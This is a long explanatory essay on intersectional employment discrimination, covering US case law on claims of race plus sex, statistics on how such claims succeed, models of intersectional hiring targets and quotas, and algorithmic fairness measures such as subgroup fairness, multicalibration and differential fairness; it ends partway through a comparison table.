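Some judges wanted to limit combined claims. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a Black woman who worked for the Army as a civilian had come third for a promotion, behind a white woman and a Black man. The federal district court in Washington accepted the reasoning of *Jefferies* but warned that it could turn job discrimination law into a "many-headed Hydra". It therefore said that a plaintiff could combine only two protected characteristics. The limit did not affect the result, because the court found her evidence too weak. It gave little weight to her statistics on Black women in the higher grades, partly because the samples were small.

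Kotkin calls the two-attribute limit arbitrary, and it would not shrink the problem much. With two sexes, five races and six religions, it would rule out the 60 groups defined by all three attributes but still allow 52 groups defined by two: 10 by race and sex, 12 by sex and religion, and 30 by race and religion. The worry about chance gaps also applies mainly to statistical claims. A woman who says her manager passed her over for being a Black woman is asking a court to examine one decision, which doesn't require comparing hundreds of groups.

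The Ninth Circuit did not follow the limit. In *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), a woman of Vietnamese descent claimed that a law school had rejected her as director of its Pacific Asian legal studies program because of her race, sex and national origin. The trial court had ruled for the university on its first search, partly because the finalists included an Asian man and a white woman. The appeals court reversed, saying that Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women share, and that judges should not look at racism and sexism separately. When the case came back in 1998, the appeals court also held that the trial court should have let a female professor testify about male colleagues' remarks and attitudes toward women, although these did not directly concern Lam. Kotkin considers this the high point for combined claims.

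A combined claim can also help a plaintiff whose evidence on each ground is thin. In *Hicks v. Gates Rubber Co.* (1987), the only Black woman among 30 security guards complained of racial slurs and of sexual assaults by a supervisor. The Tenth Circuit agreed that the racial incidents alone did not amount to a hostile workplace. But it told the trial court to reconsider the sexual harassment claim, and said the court could combine the evidence of racial and sexual hostility. A dissenting judge objected that the racial claim had failed, so there was nothing to combine. The majority's view makes more sense, because a person experiences a workplace as a whole, and racial and sexual incidents can together make it intolerable even if there are too few of either kind to do so alone. On remand, the trial court ruled for the employer again.

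More recently, the Tenth Circuit reached a similar result by different reasoning. In July 2020 it ruled for a group of workers fired by a Colorado casino, becoming the first federal appeals court to allow "sex-plus-age" discrimination claims under Title VII, according to the law review note *Tenth Circuit Ruled in Favor of Sex-Plus-Age Claims of Discrimination* (2021). Title VII does not cover age, so being older played the same role here as having young children did in *Phillips*. Law Week Colorado's *10th Circuit Says Title VII Allows “Sex-Plus-Age” Claims* reports that the court also acknowledged that the statute covers combinations of two protected characteristics, such as sex and race.

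The judges drew on *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the Supreme Court's decision earlier that summer that Title VII protects gay and transgender workers. They cited its instruction to focus on individuals, not groups (HR Dive, 2020). Under this approach, a court does not first have to decide whether Black women are a protected class. It can ask how the employer treated one woman, and the employer cannot defend itself by pointing to how it treated other women.

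In *We Do Not Live Single Issue Lives*, Beck (2022) argues that *Bostock* creates an opening for intersectional claims, and discusses the comedian Mo'Nique's suit against Netflix. Netflix paid Amy Schumer, a white woman, and Dave Chappelle, a Black man, far more than it was willing to pay her. A combined claim needs both comparisons, because the one with Schumer holds sex constant and the one with Chappelle holds race constant. The comparisons are imperfect because Schumer's and Chappelle's figures were final payments after negotiation.

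### How often combined claims succeed

Recognition has not brought plaintiffs many victories. The best-known figures are Kotkin's, which cover summary judgment, where a judge ends a case before trial because the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. She reports that employers win 96% of the time at this stage against plaintiffs who allege more than one kind of discrimination, compared with 73% in employment discrimination cases generally.

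The 96% comes from only 26 rulings by the federal trial courts in and around New York City between June 2006 and June 2007. The plaintiffs alleged sex discrimination along with either race or age discrimination. Employers won 22 cases completely and three partly, and lost one. The 73% is a national figure from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, and it isn't limited to plaintiffs with a single claim. The figure for New York and its neighboring states is 76%, which is a better comparison.

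Counting partial wins as wins for the employer also skews the result in employers' favor, because an employer facing two claims has two chances to defeat at least one. If plaintiffs are counted as successful when any claim survived, they succeeded in four of the 26 cases in Kotkin's sample, or 15%.

Other figures she cites suggest that 96% is too high to be typical. Berger, Finkelstein and Cheung studied 154 published rulings from the same region in 2001, and found that plaintiffs defeated 29% of employers' motions. In 89 cases, the plaintiff had more than one claim. If employers had won 96% of those, plaintiffs with a single claim would have had to defeat about 63% of the motions against them, about twice the overall rate. The two studies may define a win or a multiple claim differently, but Kotkin's sample probably exaggerates the gap.

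Denny (2012) made a better comparison in *Mo' Claims Mo' Problems*. Denny, then a law student, collected 162 discrimination cases that reached the Eighth Circuit between 2008 and 2010 and counted a plaintiff as successful if any claim got past summary judgment.

| Plaintiffs | More than one ground | One ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 4 of 53 (7.5%) | 33 of 109 (30.3%) |
| With a lawyer | 12.1% | 34.7% |

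Every plaintiff without a lawyer lost, and people who alleged several grounds were three times as likely to lack one. That explains part of the gap, but most of it remains among plaintiffs with lawyers. It is too large to attribute to chance, even with only four successes.

However, appealed cases are not typical. Adding the cases nobody appealed seems more likely to raise the success rate for multiple claims, although Denny suggests it would probably lower it further. A plaintiff who gets past summary judgment usually has nothing to appeal at that point, and the case goes to trial or settles, so a sample of appeals contains too many plaintiffs who lost. This affects both columns of the table, and there is no way to tell from these cases whether it affects them equally.

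A larger study that Denny summarizes examined a random 2% of more than 50,000 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. Plaintiffs with multiple claims won about 15% of the time, compared with about 31% for the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the number of employer decisions each plaintiff challenged, which counts against the idea that those with multiple claims were just desperate people who complained about everything. The researchers' model also gave nonwhite women the lowest chance of a complete win, at 11%, compared with 15% for nonwhite men, 31% for white men and 38% for white women. But the researchers could identify the plaintiff's race in only about 40% of cases, and they could not observe the many disputes that settled. If employers tend to settle strong combined claims, those that reach a judge will be weaker than combined claims as a whole.

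A more basic problem is that none of the three studies isolates the kind of claim that *Jefferies* allowed. None covers only race and sex, and none separates plaintiffs who allege a combination of grounds from those who allege several grounds as alternatives. In Denny's sample, only one of the four successful cases was about race and sex, and another was about age and military service. The studies are good evidence that people who allege several grounds usually lose, but much weaker evidence that judges are hostile to claims by Black women as Black women.

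Kotkin thinks part of the explanation lies in how the cases begin. A worker who complains to the EEOC fills in a form with boxes for race, sex, age and so on, usually without a lawyer and before she knows why the employer made its decision. An older Black woman has good reason to check all three. The form did not distinguish between "because of my race or my sex" and "because I am a Black woman", and often nobody clarified this later. The number of grounds per 100 charges rose from 113 in 1993 to 123 in 2006. Some judges see such a list as a sign that the plaintiff is guessing, and most examine each ground separately. One Alabama judge ordered plaintiffs with several grounds to drop all but one, argue a combined theory, or have a separate trial on each. In 2001 an appeals court struck down parts of his order but let him require a choice between a combined theory and separate trials.

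Even a plaintiff who clearly argues a combined claim has trouble finding evidence. The more precisely she describes her group, the fewer coworkers she can compare herself with. Denny adds that the Eighth Circuit has a strict test for pretext, which requires a plaintiff to find coworkers who had the same supervisor, were subject to the same standards and behaved in the same way. The only Black woman in a department may find nobody who meets that test and shares her race and sex, and so be unable to show a pattern.

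Kotkin proposes admitting more kinds of evidence. Courts would consider how the employer treated white women, Black men and other minority workers, as the Ninth Circuit did when it admitted the professor's testimony in *Lam*. Plaintiffs would also call social scientists to explain stereotypes about people with particular combinations of traits, such as older Black women. This would help most against an employer biased against several groups, and much less against one like the first firm in the hiring tables, which treats white women and Black men well. A plaintiff suing that firm would still have to rely on its record with Black women, or on what its managers said and did to her.

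## The case for setting hiring targets by race and sex together

A combined claim lets a Black woman sue after an employer has turned her away, but plaintiffs who allege several grounds usually lose. Some economists and computer scientists have instead studied how an employer should hire if it wants a representative workforce. They recommend intersectional targets, which set a minimum number or a score adjustment for each combination of attributes, so that Black women, Black men, white women and white men each have their own. Two mathematical results support this idea by showing that separate targets for race and sex usually fail to produce a representative workforce, though the gap can be tiny and the people who lose out are often not Black women.

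### Adjusting scores separately for race and sex

Carvalho, Pradelski and Williams (2025), in *Affirmative Action with Multidimensional Identities*, study an employer or college that scores its applicants, adjusts the scores by group, and accepts everyone above a cutoff. They ask whether a given kind of policy can produce a "representative outcome", in which every combined group has the same acceptance rate. They take no position on whether anyone should practice affirmative action.

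In this model, a non-intersectional policy makes one adjustment for each attribute. In the simplest version, it adds *a* points for women and *b* points for Black applicants, so a Black woman gets *a* + *b*. The adjustments could also multiply scores or do something more complicated, as long as they can turn any score into any other and their order makes no difference. An intersectional policy can give Black women a further adjustment, up or down.

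Suppose the employer accepts half of all applicants. For every group to have a 50% acceptance rate, each group's median score must equal the cutoff after adjustment. White men get no adjustment, so their median sets the cutoff. The employer must then choose *a* to raise white women's median to the cutoff and *b* to raise Black men's. Black women's adjustment is then fixed at *a* + *b*, which brings their median to the cutoff only by coincidence. The same argument applies to other acceptance rates, with a different percentile in place of the median.

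Carvalho and colleagues prove that a separate policy can produce a representative outcome if and only if the racial gap at that point is the same among women as among men. This means race and sex must not interact on the scale the policy uses, which is points if it adds to scores and ratios if it multiplies them.

Carvalho and colleagues describe the failure as "generic", meaning that, in a technical sense, separate policies almost never work. If a separate policy fails for one set of score distributions, it also fails for all sufficiently similar ones. If it works, an arbitrarily small change in the distributions can make it fail. This result concerns exact equality. They also show that in the generic case separate policies can't get arbitrarily close to a representative outcome, but the remaining gap could still be as small as a tenth of a percentage point. If race and sex barely interact,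 separate adjustments will work almost perfectly.

The theorem also covers any set of target shares, not just proportional ones, and it still applies if the employer treats every combined group but one separately. In an extension where people first decide whether to pay for training, knowing how the policy will affect their chances, the employer still generally needs a separate adjustment for each combined group.

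Under an intersectional policy, the employer gives each combination of race and sex its proportional share of the jobs and fills that share with the group's highest scorers. In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants for 200 jobs, it would hire the top fifth of each group, including 10 Black women.

### An example in which Black men lose

Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the problem with a population that is 10% Black, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. Scores are normally distributed in every group, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for all women, 0.25 for Black men and 1 for white men. The employer, which accepts half of the applicants, then adds 0.925 to women's scores and 0.375 to Black applicants' scores.

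| Group | Mean score | Accepted without the policy | Boost | Accepted with the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 1 | 70.6% | 0 | 51.5% |
| White women | 0 | 32.3% | 0.925 | 48.5% |
| Black men | 0.25 | 41.7% | 0.375 | 36.8% |
| Black women | 0 | 32.3% | 1.3 | 63.2% |

With the policy, men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all have acceptance rates of about 50%. But Black men's rate has fallen, even though the policy raised their scores. Women are half the pool, so their large boost raises the cutoff by 0.5, from about 0.46 to 0.96, while Black men's boost is only 0.375. Black men's mean after the boost is 0.625, about a third of a standard deviation below the new cutoff, so with normally distributed scores 37% of them are accepted. Black women's mean is the same distance above the cutoff, so 63% of them are accepted.

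The employer now accepts Black men at 58% of the rate for Black women, but it would think it had solved the problem if it checked race and sex only separately.

To accept 50% of every group, the employer could add 1 to all women's scores and 0.75 to Black men's. Black women would then get 1 instead of the 1.75 they would get from separate boosts of this size for sex and race. Their acceptance rate would fall from 63% to 50%, so in this example they do better under separate adjustments than under intersectional ones.

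Which group loses depends on the numbers. If the sexes are swapped, as might suit a profession where women score higher, Black women's acceptance rate falls from 42% to 37% in the same calculation. Black women can also remain at a disadvantage when they face an extra penalty of their own. If mean scores are 0 for white men, −0.25 for white women and Black men, and −1 for Black women, boosts of about 0.3 for women and 0.5 for Black applicants balance acceptance rates by both race and sex. Black women's rate doubles from 20% to 41%, but Black men's reaches 59%.

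Sometimes a separate policy can't even move every group in the right direction. Suppose white men and Black women are overrepresented, while white women and Black men are underrepresented. White women gain only if the boost for women exceeds the rise in the cutoff, and Black men gain only if the boost for Black applicants does too. Black women get both boosts, so they become even more overrepresented. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the Dutch parliament had the same pattern of over- and underrepresentation in 2013, with ethnic minorities in place of Black people.

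### Minimum numbers for a biased employer

An employer can also leave scores alone and set minimum numbers for particular groups. A well-known example is the Rooney Rule, which began in American professional football. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022) describes it as a requirement to interview at least one candidate from a disadvantaged group, in the hope that the employer will then see the candidate's real worth. Some organizations have used variants for final decisions, such as board appointments. An employer with one such rule for women and another for Black candidates can satisfy both by interviewing one Black woman, or by interviewing a white woman and a Black man but no Black women.

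Mehrotra and colleagues study how well minimums correct for bias. In their model, each applicant has a true value to the employer, but the employer underrates some groups. It might rate women at 0.9 of their true value and Black people at 0.8. The biases multiply, so it rates Black women at 0.72. It then hires the applicants it rates highest, subject to any minimums. The researchers compare the true value of those hires with the value of the best possible selection.

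Mehrotra and colleagues' most important assumption is that true value has the same distribution in every group, with each person's value drawn independently. The best selection therefore takes about the same share of each group, apart from chance, so proportional hiring is also best for the employer. If unequal schooling has left some groups with fewer skills by the time they apply, the assumption fails, and proportional minimums may lower the total value of the employer's hires. Carvalho and colleagues don't need the assumption, since they let scores differ between groups for any reason. But they take proportional representation as the goal, while Mehrotra and colleagues derive it from the employer's interests.

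Earlier work had shown that a well-chosen minimum recovers nearly all the lost value in a large pool when there is only one disadvantaged group. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that this fails for two overlapping groups if the only minimums are for each group as a whole. As in the first hiring table, the totals by race and sex don't determine how many people are hired from each of the four groups, so a biased employer will choose whichever mix looks best to it.

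In the most striking case, the four groups are equal in size, half of the applicants are hired, applicants' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and bias is almost total. The table shows this case for 400 applicants and 200 jobs, with equally strong bias by race and by sex.

| Minimums | White men hired | White women hired | Black men hired | Black women hired | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
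| None | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 125 |
| Half women, half Black | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A third women, a third Black | 100 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 133 |
| 50 from each combined group | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

With separate minimums of a half for women and for Black people, the employer hires every white man and every Black woman, and nobody else. Each Black woman counts toward both minimums, which leaves more places for white men. The resulting group of hires is worse than the one the employer would have chosen with no minimums. Separate minimums of a third do better but achieve only 8/9 of the best possible value, and Mehrotra and colleagues show that no other pair can beat that in this case.

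However, almost total bias is an extreme assumption, and the loss shrinks quickly as bias falls. Suppose the employer values white women and Black men at half their true worth, and Black women at a quarter. Without minimums, it gets 92% of the best possible value and hires 11% of Black women, compared with 78% of white men. With separate minimums of a half, it gets 99.6% of the best possible value and hires 56% each of white men and Black women, and 44% each of white women and Black men. With the milder biases of 0.9 and 0.8, separate minimums lose only about a thousandth of 1%, and the four hiring rates are within a percentage point of each other. An employer that cares about the quality of its hires therefore has little reason to prefer combined minimums to separate ones unless its bias is severe. The choice between separate minimums and none matters much more.

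Combined minimums are practical because whoever sets them needs to know only the sizes of the groups. An employer that must hire a nearly proportional number from each combined group recovers nearly all the value in a large enough pool, however biased it is between groups, as long as it ranks people correctly within each one. The result fails if prejudice also distorts how the employer compares Black women with one another. In small pools, the best people often don't match the groups' exact proportions. The best 200 of the earlier 1,000 applicants would typically include between 7 and 13 Black women, so a minimum of 10 would sometimes be too high.

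Carvalho and colleagues reply that this model is one of their special cases, where a different policy that corrects for race and sex separately would work. If the employer rates women at 0.9 of their true value and Black people at 0.8, it can divide women's scores by 0.9 and Black applicants' scores by 0.8. Black women get both corrections, which exactly undoes the bias. This is right, but someone has to know how large each bias is to apply the policy, and an employer that knew this might not need a policy.

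Mehrotra and colleagues also find that separate minimums can be enough. If a Black woman at the cutoff loses as many points as a white woman and a Black man combined, proportional minimums by race and by sex recover nearly everything lost to bias. Whether separate minimums work therefore depends on how the penalties combine. The researchers base their multiplying model partly on a study of Swedish fellowship reviewers, who seemed to scale down women's scores relative to those of equally productive men. Women with no connection to the committee did worse than both other women and unconnected men. This is evidence of a combined disadvantage from sex and lack of connections, not from sex and race.

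### What happened on party lists and in reserved places

The table's prediction that separate minimums favor white men and Black women resembles what happened in Belgian and Dutch politics. For *Quotas and intersectionality* (2014), Celis, Erzeel and colleagues interviewed 23 people involved in choosing candidates for four main parties in each country. Both countries had more ethnic minority women than ethnic minority men in politics.

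Carvalho and colleagues attribute this pattern to separate quotas for women and minorities, but the study does not go that far. The pattern appeared both in Belgium, which had legally binding gender quotas, and in the Netherlands, which did not. Celis and colleagues concluded that gender quotas mattered less than parties' general concern for diversity, how parties had organized around gender and ethnicity, and their leaders' strategy. Mügge and Damstra (2013), in *Gender en etniciteit in de Tweede Kamer*, report that some Dutch parties had target numbers, which may have had a similar effect to quotas. They also found that minority women were better represented in the Dutch parliament than either minority men or majority women.

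Party officials gave an explanation close to the theory, even if formal quotas were not the main cause. Celis and Erzeel (2017), in *The Complementarity Advantage*, argue that Belgian parties preferred minority women because they differed from the incumbents in both ethnicity and sex. A party could make its list look more representative while bringing in only a few newcomers. *The Complementarity Mechanism*, which draws on 25 interviews with party officials, adds that minority women seemed the least threatening to incumbents' power. This is a reason to doubt the number of minority women as a measure of success, since the white men already in office also benefited. The pattern isn't universal. In the 2018 Flemish local elections, candidates of Turkish or North African origin were split about evenly between men and women, and men did better in the most diverse districts.

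Çelebi (2024), in *Diversity Preferences and Affirmative Action*, calculates how large a share of places a dominant group can take without changing the totals by race or sex. If four groups each deserve a quarter of the places, white men can take half. The other half would have to go to Black women, as in the second row of the table above.

Çelebi also shows that with separate totals for race and sex, an applicant can lose a job because a competitor withdraws. Suppose two Black men, one Black woman, one white man and two white women apply for four jobs, and the employer wants two men, two women, two Black people and two white people. It can hire one person from each combination of race and sex. If the white man withdraws, the employer must hire both Black men to get two men. They also meet the target of two Black people, so the other two jobs go to the white women and the Black woman loses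 her place.

Targets for combined groups can also fail if the rules for filling them are bad. From 1995 to 2020, India's main rule for government jobs reserved some posts for members of historically disadvantaged castes, and set aside some of both the reserved and the open posts for women. Members of those castes could also compete for open posts, but only if they ranked high enough among all applicants, which meant the top two when there were two open posts. Çelebi gives an example with three posts: one open to everyone, one open to women of any caste, and one for a woman from a reserved caste.

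| Applicant | Score | Post | Post if the reserved-caste man scores 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man, general category | 6 | Open | Open |
| First woman, reserved caste | 4 | Open, for a woman | Reserved |
| Man, reserved caste | 3 | None | None |
| Second woman, reserved caste | 2 | Reserved | None |
| Woman, general category | 1 | None | Open, for a woman |

When the reserved-caste man's score rises from 3 to 5, he pushes the first reserved-caste woman out of the top two. She can no longer compete for the open women's post, so she takes the reserved one from the second woman. The open women's post goes to the woman who scored 1. The man still gets no post, but the second woman loses hers because his score rose. She could have kept a job by hiding her caste. Çelebi proves that no consistent set of preferences could produce this rule's choices. The rule led to hundreds of court cases before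 India abandoned it.

Brazil's public universities had a different problem under a 2012 law. They reserved some places for students who qualified by race, some for those who qualified by income, and some for those who qualified by both, but students who qualified by both could not compete for places reserved for either one. In Çelebi's example, a student with a score of 2 wins the low-income place. If she also qualified by race, she would have to compete for the place reserved for both, and would lose to someone who scored 3. The low-income place would go to a student who scored 1. A later rule fixed this by letting students with both disadvantages compete for places reserved for either one. So a target for Black women should be a minimum and not stop them from competing for other places.

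### The cost to other applicants and the law

Because the number of jobs is fixed, a target that raises one group's acceptance rate lowers another's. In Carvalho and colleagues' example, equal rates for all four groups would lower white men's acceptance rate from 71% to 50%. To be accepted, a white man would need a score above 1 before any boost, a Black man above 0.25 and a woman above 0. If the scores are accurate, the employer is turning away a white man who scored 0.9 and accepting a woman who scored 0.1. If the gaps come entirely from biased scoring, as in one version of the model, he only seemed better, and the adjustment gives her the job she should have had. Much of the argument about targets is about which of these is true, which can't be settled mathematically.

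Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that giving priority to some groups means giving less to others. They mention a lawsuit, since dropped, in which the US Justice Department accused Yale of bias against Asian American and white applicants. Their model leaves out how people react to a policy over time. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Carvalho and colleagues note the objection that such policies could increase inequality by making group differences more prominent. They also note a broader objection to sorting people into groups at all and, like Judge Wangelin, worry that the number of groups might grow without limit.

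Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers in the United States from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. The ban applies to separate boosts for race and sex as well as to intersectional ones.

Minimum numbers are legally risky too. In 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court allowed employers to adopt limited voluntary plans to correct marked imbalances in jobs that had traditionally excluded Black people or women. A permanent quota for Black women would go well beyond what those decisions approved. The Court's 2023 ruling against race-based affirmative action in college admissions was not about employers, but it makes the older decisions look less secure. In a 2026 opinion, the Justice Department objected even to liability that might push employers toward race-based decisions, so it would presumably object more strongly to explicit targets.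 A Black man who lost a job because of such a target could also argue, following *Jefferies*, that the employer had discriminated against him as a Black man.

Other countries allow much more. South Africa has race and gender representation requirements in hiring, for example, and India's constitution provides for affirmative action.

Employers that can't set targets can still count their hires by race and sex together. Carvalho and colleagues recommend this to any organization that wants to reduce underrepresentation, because separate tables for race and sex would not have shown the fall in Black men's acceptance rate. In the reports Çelebi examined, Apple gave separate figures for race and for sex, while Google gave the percentages of men and women within each race.

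## The case for checking every subgroup an algorithm might harm

Kearns and colleagues illustrate fairness gerrymandering with an algorithm that accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, it accepts 50% of each sex and each race, so it passes separate audits by sex and by race.

With two yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can check all four groups. This gets harder when age, religion, disability and national origin matter too. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 full combinations, or 59,048 groups if partial combinations such as disabled women also count. Nobody could sensibly set a hiring target for each one. Some computer scientists therefore propose that a program search for the groups an algorithm treats worst, and that developers retrain the algorithm until the search finds no serious problems.

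The search can't cover every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any algorithm that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. "Every subgroup" therefore means every subgroup in a family that the auditor defines in advance using protected attributes. The family might contain all combinations of those attributes, or all groups defined by whether a weighted sum of them passes a threshold.

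### Subgroup fairness and small groups

The condition that Kearns and colleagues propose is called subgroup fairness. For each group in the family, the auditor takes the gap between the group's selection rate and the overall rate, and multiplies it by the group's share of all applicants. The result must stay within a limit, γ (gamma), for every group:

share of applicants × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

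Another version replaces selection rates with false positive rates, which measure how often the algorithm says yes to people whose correct answer is no.

In the example above, Black women are a quarter of applicants and their rate is 50 percentage points below average, so their score is 0.125. The firm in the first hiring table also rejected every Black woman, but Black women were 5% of its applicants and its overall rate was 20%. Their score is 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01, so the firm passes if the limit is 0.01 or higher.

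White men in that table get the same score, 0.01, because they are half of the applicants and the firm hired 18% of them, two percentage points below the overall rate (0.5 × 0.02). White women and Black men also score 0.01. The score is how many hires a group is above or below its proportional share, divided by the total number of applicants, and each of the four groups is ten hires away from its share. Subgroup fairness therefore treats the loss of ten jobs among 500 white men as equal to the loss of ten jobs among 50 Black women, even though none of the Black women were hired.

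In the second hiring table, the firm hires 8% of Black women and 20.5% of applicants overall, which gives Black women a score of about 0.006. Men as a whole score higher, at about 0.008, because they are 65% of applicants. An auditor looking for the largest violation would report the gap between men and women, which passes the four-fifths rule, rather than the fact that the firm hires Black women at 36% of white men's rate.

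A lower limit would catch both firms, but it would be very strict for large groups. At a limit of 0.005, Black women's rate could differ from the overall rate by up to ten percentage points, and white men's by only one.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to this weighting by size. They imagine an algorithm that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its score is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, its score is 0.007, although the algorithm treats its members just as badly.

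Kearns and colleagues include the weight because a tiny group's selection rate can be far from average by luck, and because the weight makes it possible to estimate every group's score reliably from one reasonably large dataset. These are good reasons not to accuse an employer on the basis of three applicants. But the weight also discounts strong evidence. If each of the 50 Black women in the first table had a 20% chance of a job, the chance of the firm rejecting all of them would be about 1 in 70,000.

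### Searching for the worst-treated group

A computer can check 59,048 groups one at a time. But 30 yes-or-no attributes define about 200 trillion groups, so it needs a way to find the group harmed most without listing them all.

Kearns and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a program gets examples with yes-or-no labels and has to find a rule, from a given family, that predicts the labels better than guessing, even if no rule fits perfectly. An auditor can treat the algorithm's decisions as the labels and try to predict them from protected attributes alone. If the algorithm treats some group differently, membership in that group helps predict the decisions. In the opening example, someone who guesses "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.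 Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions well identifies a group that the algorithm treats differently.

Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve this learning problem quickly in every case, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes. But ordinary methods such as logistic regression often solve such problems in practice, and they work just as well for auditing. The auditor doesn't need to see the other information the algorithm uses, which a vendor may want to keep secret. If the auditor finds a badly treated group, they can confirm it by counting, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

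To train a fairer model, Kearns and colleagues set two programs against each other, a learner and an auditor. The version for false positives works like this:

1. The learner starts with a model that ignores fairness.
2. The auditor looks at the average behavior of all the models so far, and searches for the group with the largest weighted gap in false positives.
3. If the gap exceeds the limit, the auditor adds a penalty that makes it costlier for the learner to say yes to members of that group, or cheaper if the group has too few false positives.
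4. The learner trains a new model that minimizes its errors plus the average of the penalties so far.
5. The two programs repeat steps 2 to 4 until the results settle down.

The final product picks one of these models at random for each new case. This can make the average rates fair, but two identical applicants could get different answers, and an employer might struggle to explain the difference to the one it rejected.

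Kearns and colleagues tested the method on Communities and Crime, a public dataset of 1,994 US communities. The model used 122 features to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. The auditor used 18 features related to race, such as the percentages of residents and of police officers from each racial group, and could define a group by any weighted sum of them. A false positive was a lower-crime community that the model labeled high-crime.

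Most runs settled within about 8,000 rounds. Varying the limit gave the researchers a range of models. One model made errors on about 12% of communities and had an unfairness score of 0.025. That score would allow a group of lower-crime communities making up a tenth of the data to have a false positive rate 25 percentage points from the average. Another had an error of about 21%, but the auditor could find no unfairness in it. Always predicting lower crime would give an error of 30%, so removing the measured unfairness eliminated about half of the model's advantage over that guess.

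The experiment shows that the method can work, but it provides little evidence about Black women in hiring. The groups were sets of communities, not people, and the 18 features did not include sex. The researchers also measured the results on the communities they had trained on, so the error could be higher elsewhere.

### Scores that are accurate for every group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a different condition, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It concerns the accuracy of scores rather than who gets selected. Scores are calibrated if the predicted chances match how often the outcome occurs. For example, if an algorithm gives a set of applicants a 60% chance of succeeding in a job, about 60% of them should succeed. Multicalibration requires this at every score level and within every group in the family.

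Suppose an algorithm gives 400 applicants a score of 60%.

| Group | Applicants | Would succeed | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black women | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The original score is right for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, since 120 of the 200 people in each group would succeed. But it is 20 percentage points too low for Black women. An employer with a cutoff of 70% would reject all of them, although 80 of the 100 would have succeeded.

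To correct the scores, a program searches for a group whose results differ from its score by more than a small tolerance, then adjusts the members' scores to match the results. It repeats the search because correcting one group can make the scores of an overlapping group less accurate. Here it might first raise Black women's scores to 80%, then raise white men's, and then lower those of the other two groups.

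The loop has to end because each correction makes the scores more accurate. Each one lowers the average squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions are from results, by the group's share of applicants times the square of the correction. Raising Black women's scores reduces the error from 0.24 to 0.23, and the other corrections reduce it to 0.20. If the program corrects only gaps of at least ten points that affect at least 5% of applicants, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.0005, so the program can make at most 480 corrections before the error reaches zero. Finding the groups is as hard as it is for subgroup fairness, but this method improves accuracy instead of reducing it.

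Accurate scores can still lead to very unequal hiring. If Black women do worse at a firm because nobody there will train them, a multicalibrated score will correctly predict this, and a firm with a fixed cutoff will hire fewer of them. Foulds and colleagues consider multicalibration a weaker condition from a civil rights perspective because it concerns the reliability of estimates rather than how outcomes are distributed.

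The fairness of the scores also depends on which outcome they predict. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that chose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Its predictions were roughly right for both races, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score because the health system spent less on them. Calibrating the cost predictions more carefully for every group would not have solved this.

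Correcting scores is also difficult in hiring because a firm usually learns how people perform only if it hires them. The first firm hired no Black women, so it has no performance data to use in correcting their scores. In the United States, correcting scores separately by race and sex could also violate the 1991 ban on such adjustments to employment test scores.

### Limiting the ratio between any two groups

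Foulds and colleagues propose differential fairness, which compares every full combination of attributes with every other, whatever the size of the groups. For each possible decision, the ratio of any two groups' rates must lie between e^−ε and e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) sets the limit. The smallest ε that meets this condition is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. It is zero if all groups have the same rates, and an impact ratio of exactly 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.223.

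In the second hiring table, the largest gap in hiring rates is between white men, at 22%, and Black women, at 8%. The natural logarithm of 0.22/0.08 is about 1.0, more than four times the value for the four-fifths rule. The same calculation gives 0.17 when comparing men with women, and 0.19 when comparing white with Black applicants.

Because a larger group's rate is an average of the rates within it, a limit on the full combinations also protects every larger group. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor needs to check only the 1,024 full combinations, not all 59,048 groups. A limit under subgroup fairness doesn't protect larger groups in this way, because small shortfalls add up. In the second table, white women score 0.0015 and Black women 0.006, but women as a whole score almost 0.008.

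The measure has no finite value when a group has no hires. In the first table, the ratio of Black men's hiring rate to Black women's is infinite. Foulds and colleagues can avoid this by adding the same small number of imaginary acceptances and rejections to each group. Adding one of each would make ε 2.6, and adding a tenth of each would make it 4.9. Either figure shows an extreme disparity, but with many tiny groups the result could depend more on the imaginary applicants than on the real ones. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that this approach may miss high-risk groups that barely appear in the data.

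Another objection is that equal rates may be the wrong goal. Foulds and colleagues argue that differences in measured merit often result from poverty, racism and other unfair conditions, and they assume that groups do not differ much in potential. For people who reject that assumption, they offer a weaker measure called bias amplification, which subtracts the ε of the historical data from the ε of the algorithm. An algorithm that reproduces past disparities scores zero. They also offer a version that compares groups only within a category, such as a university department, so it permits an overall gap in admissions if women apply more often to departments that reject most people.

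The table compares the three conditions on the two firms from the opening section.

| Condition | First firm, which hired no Black women | Second firm, which hired 8% of them | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
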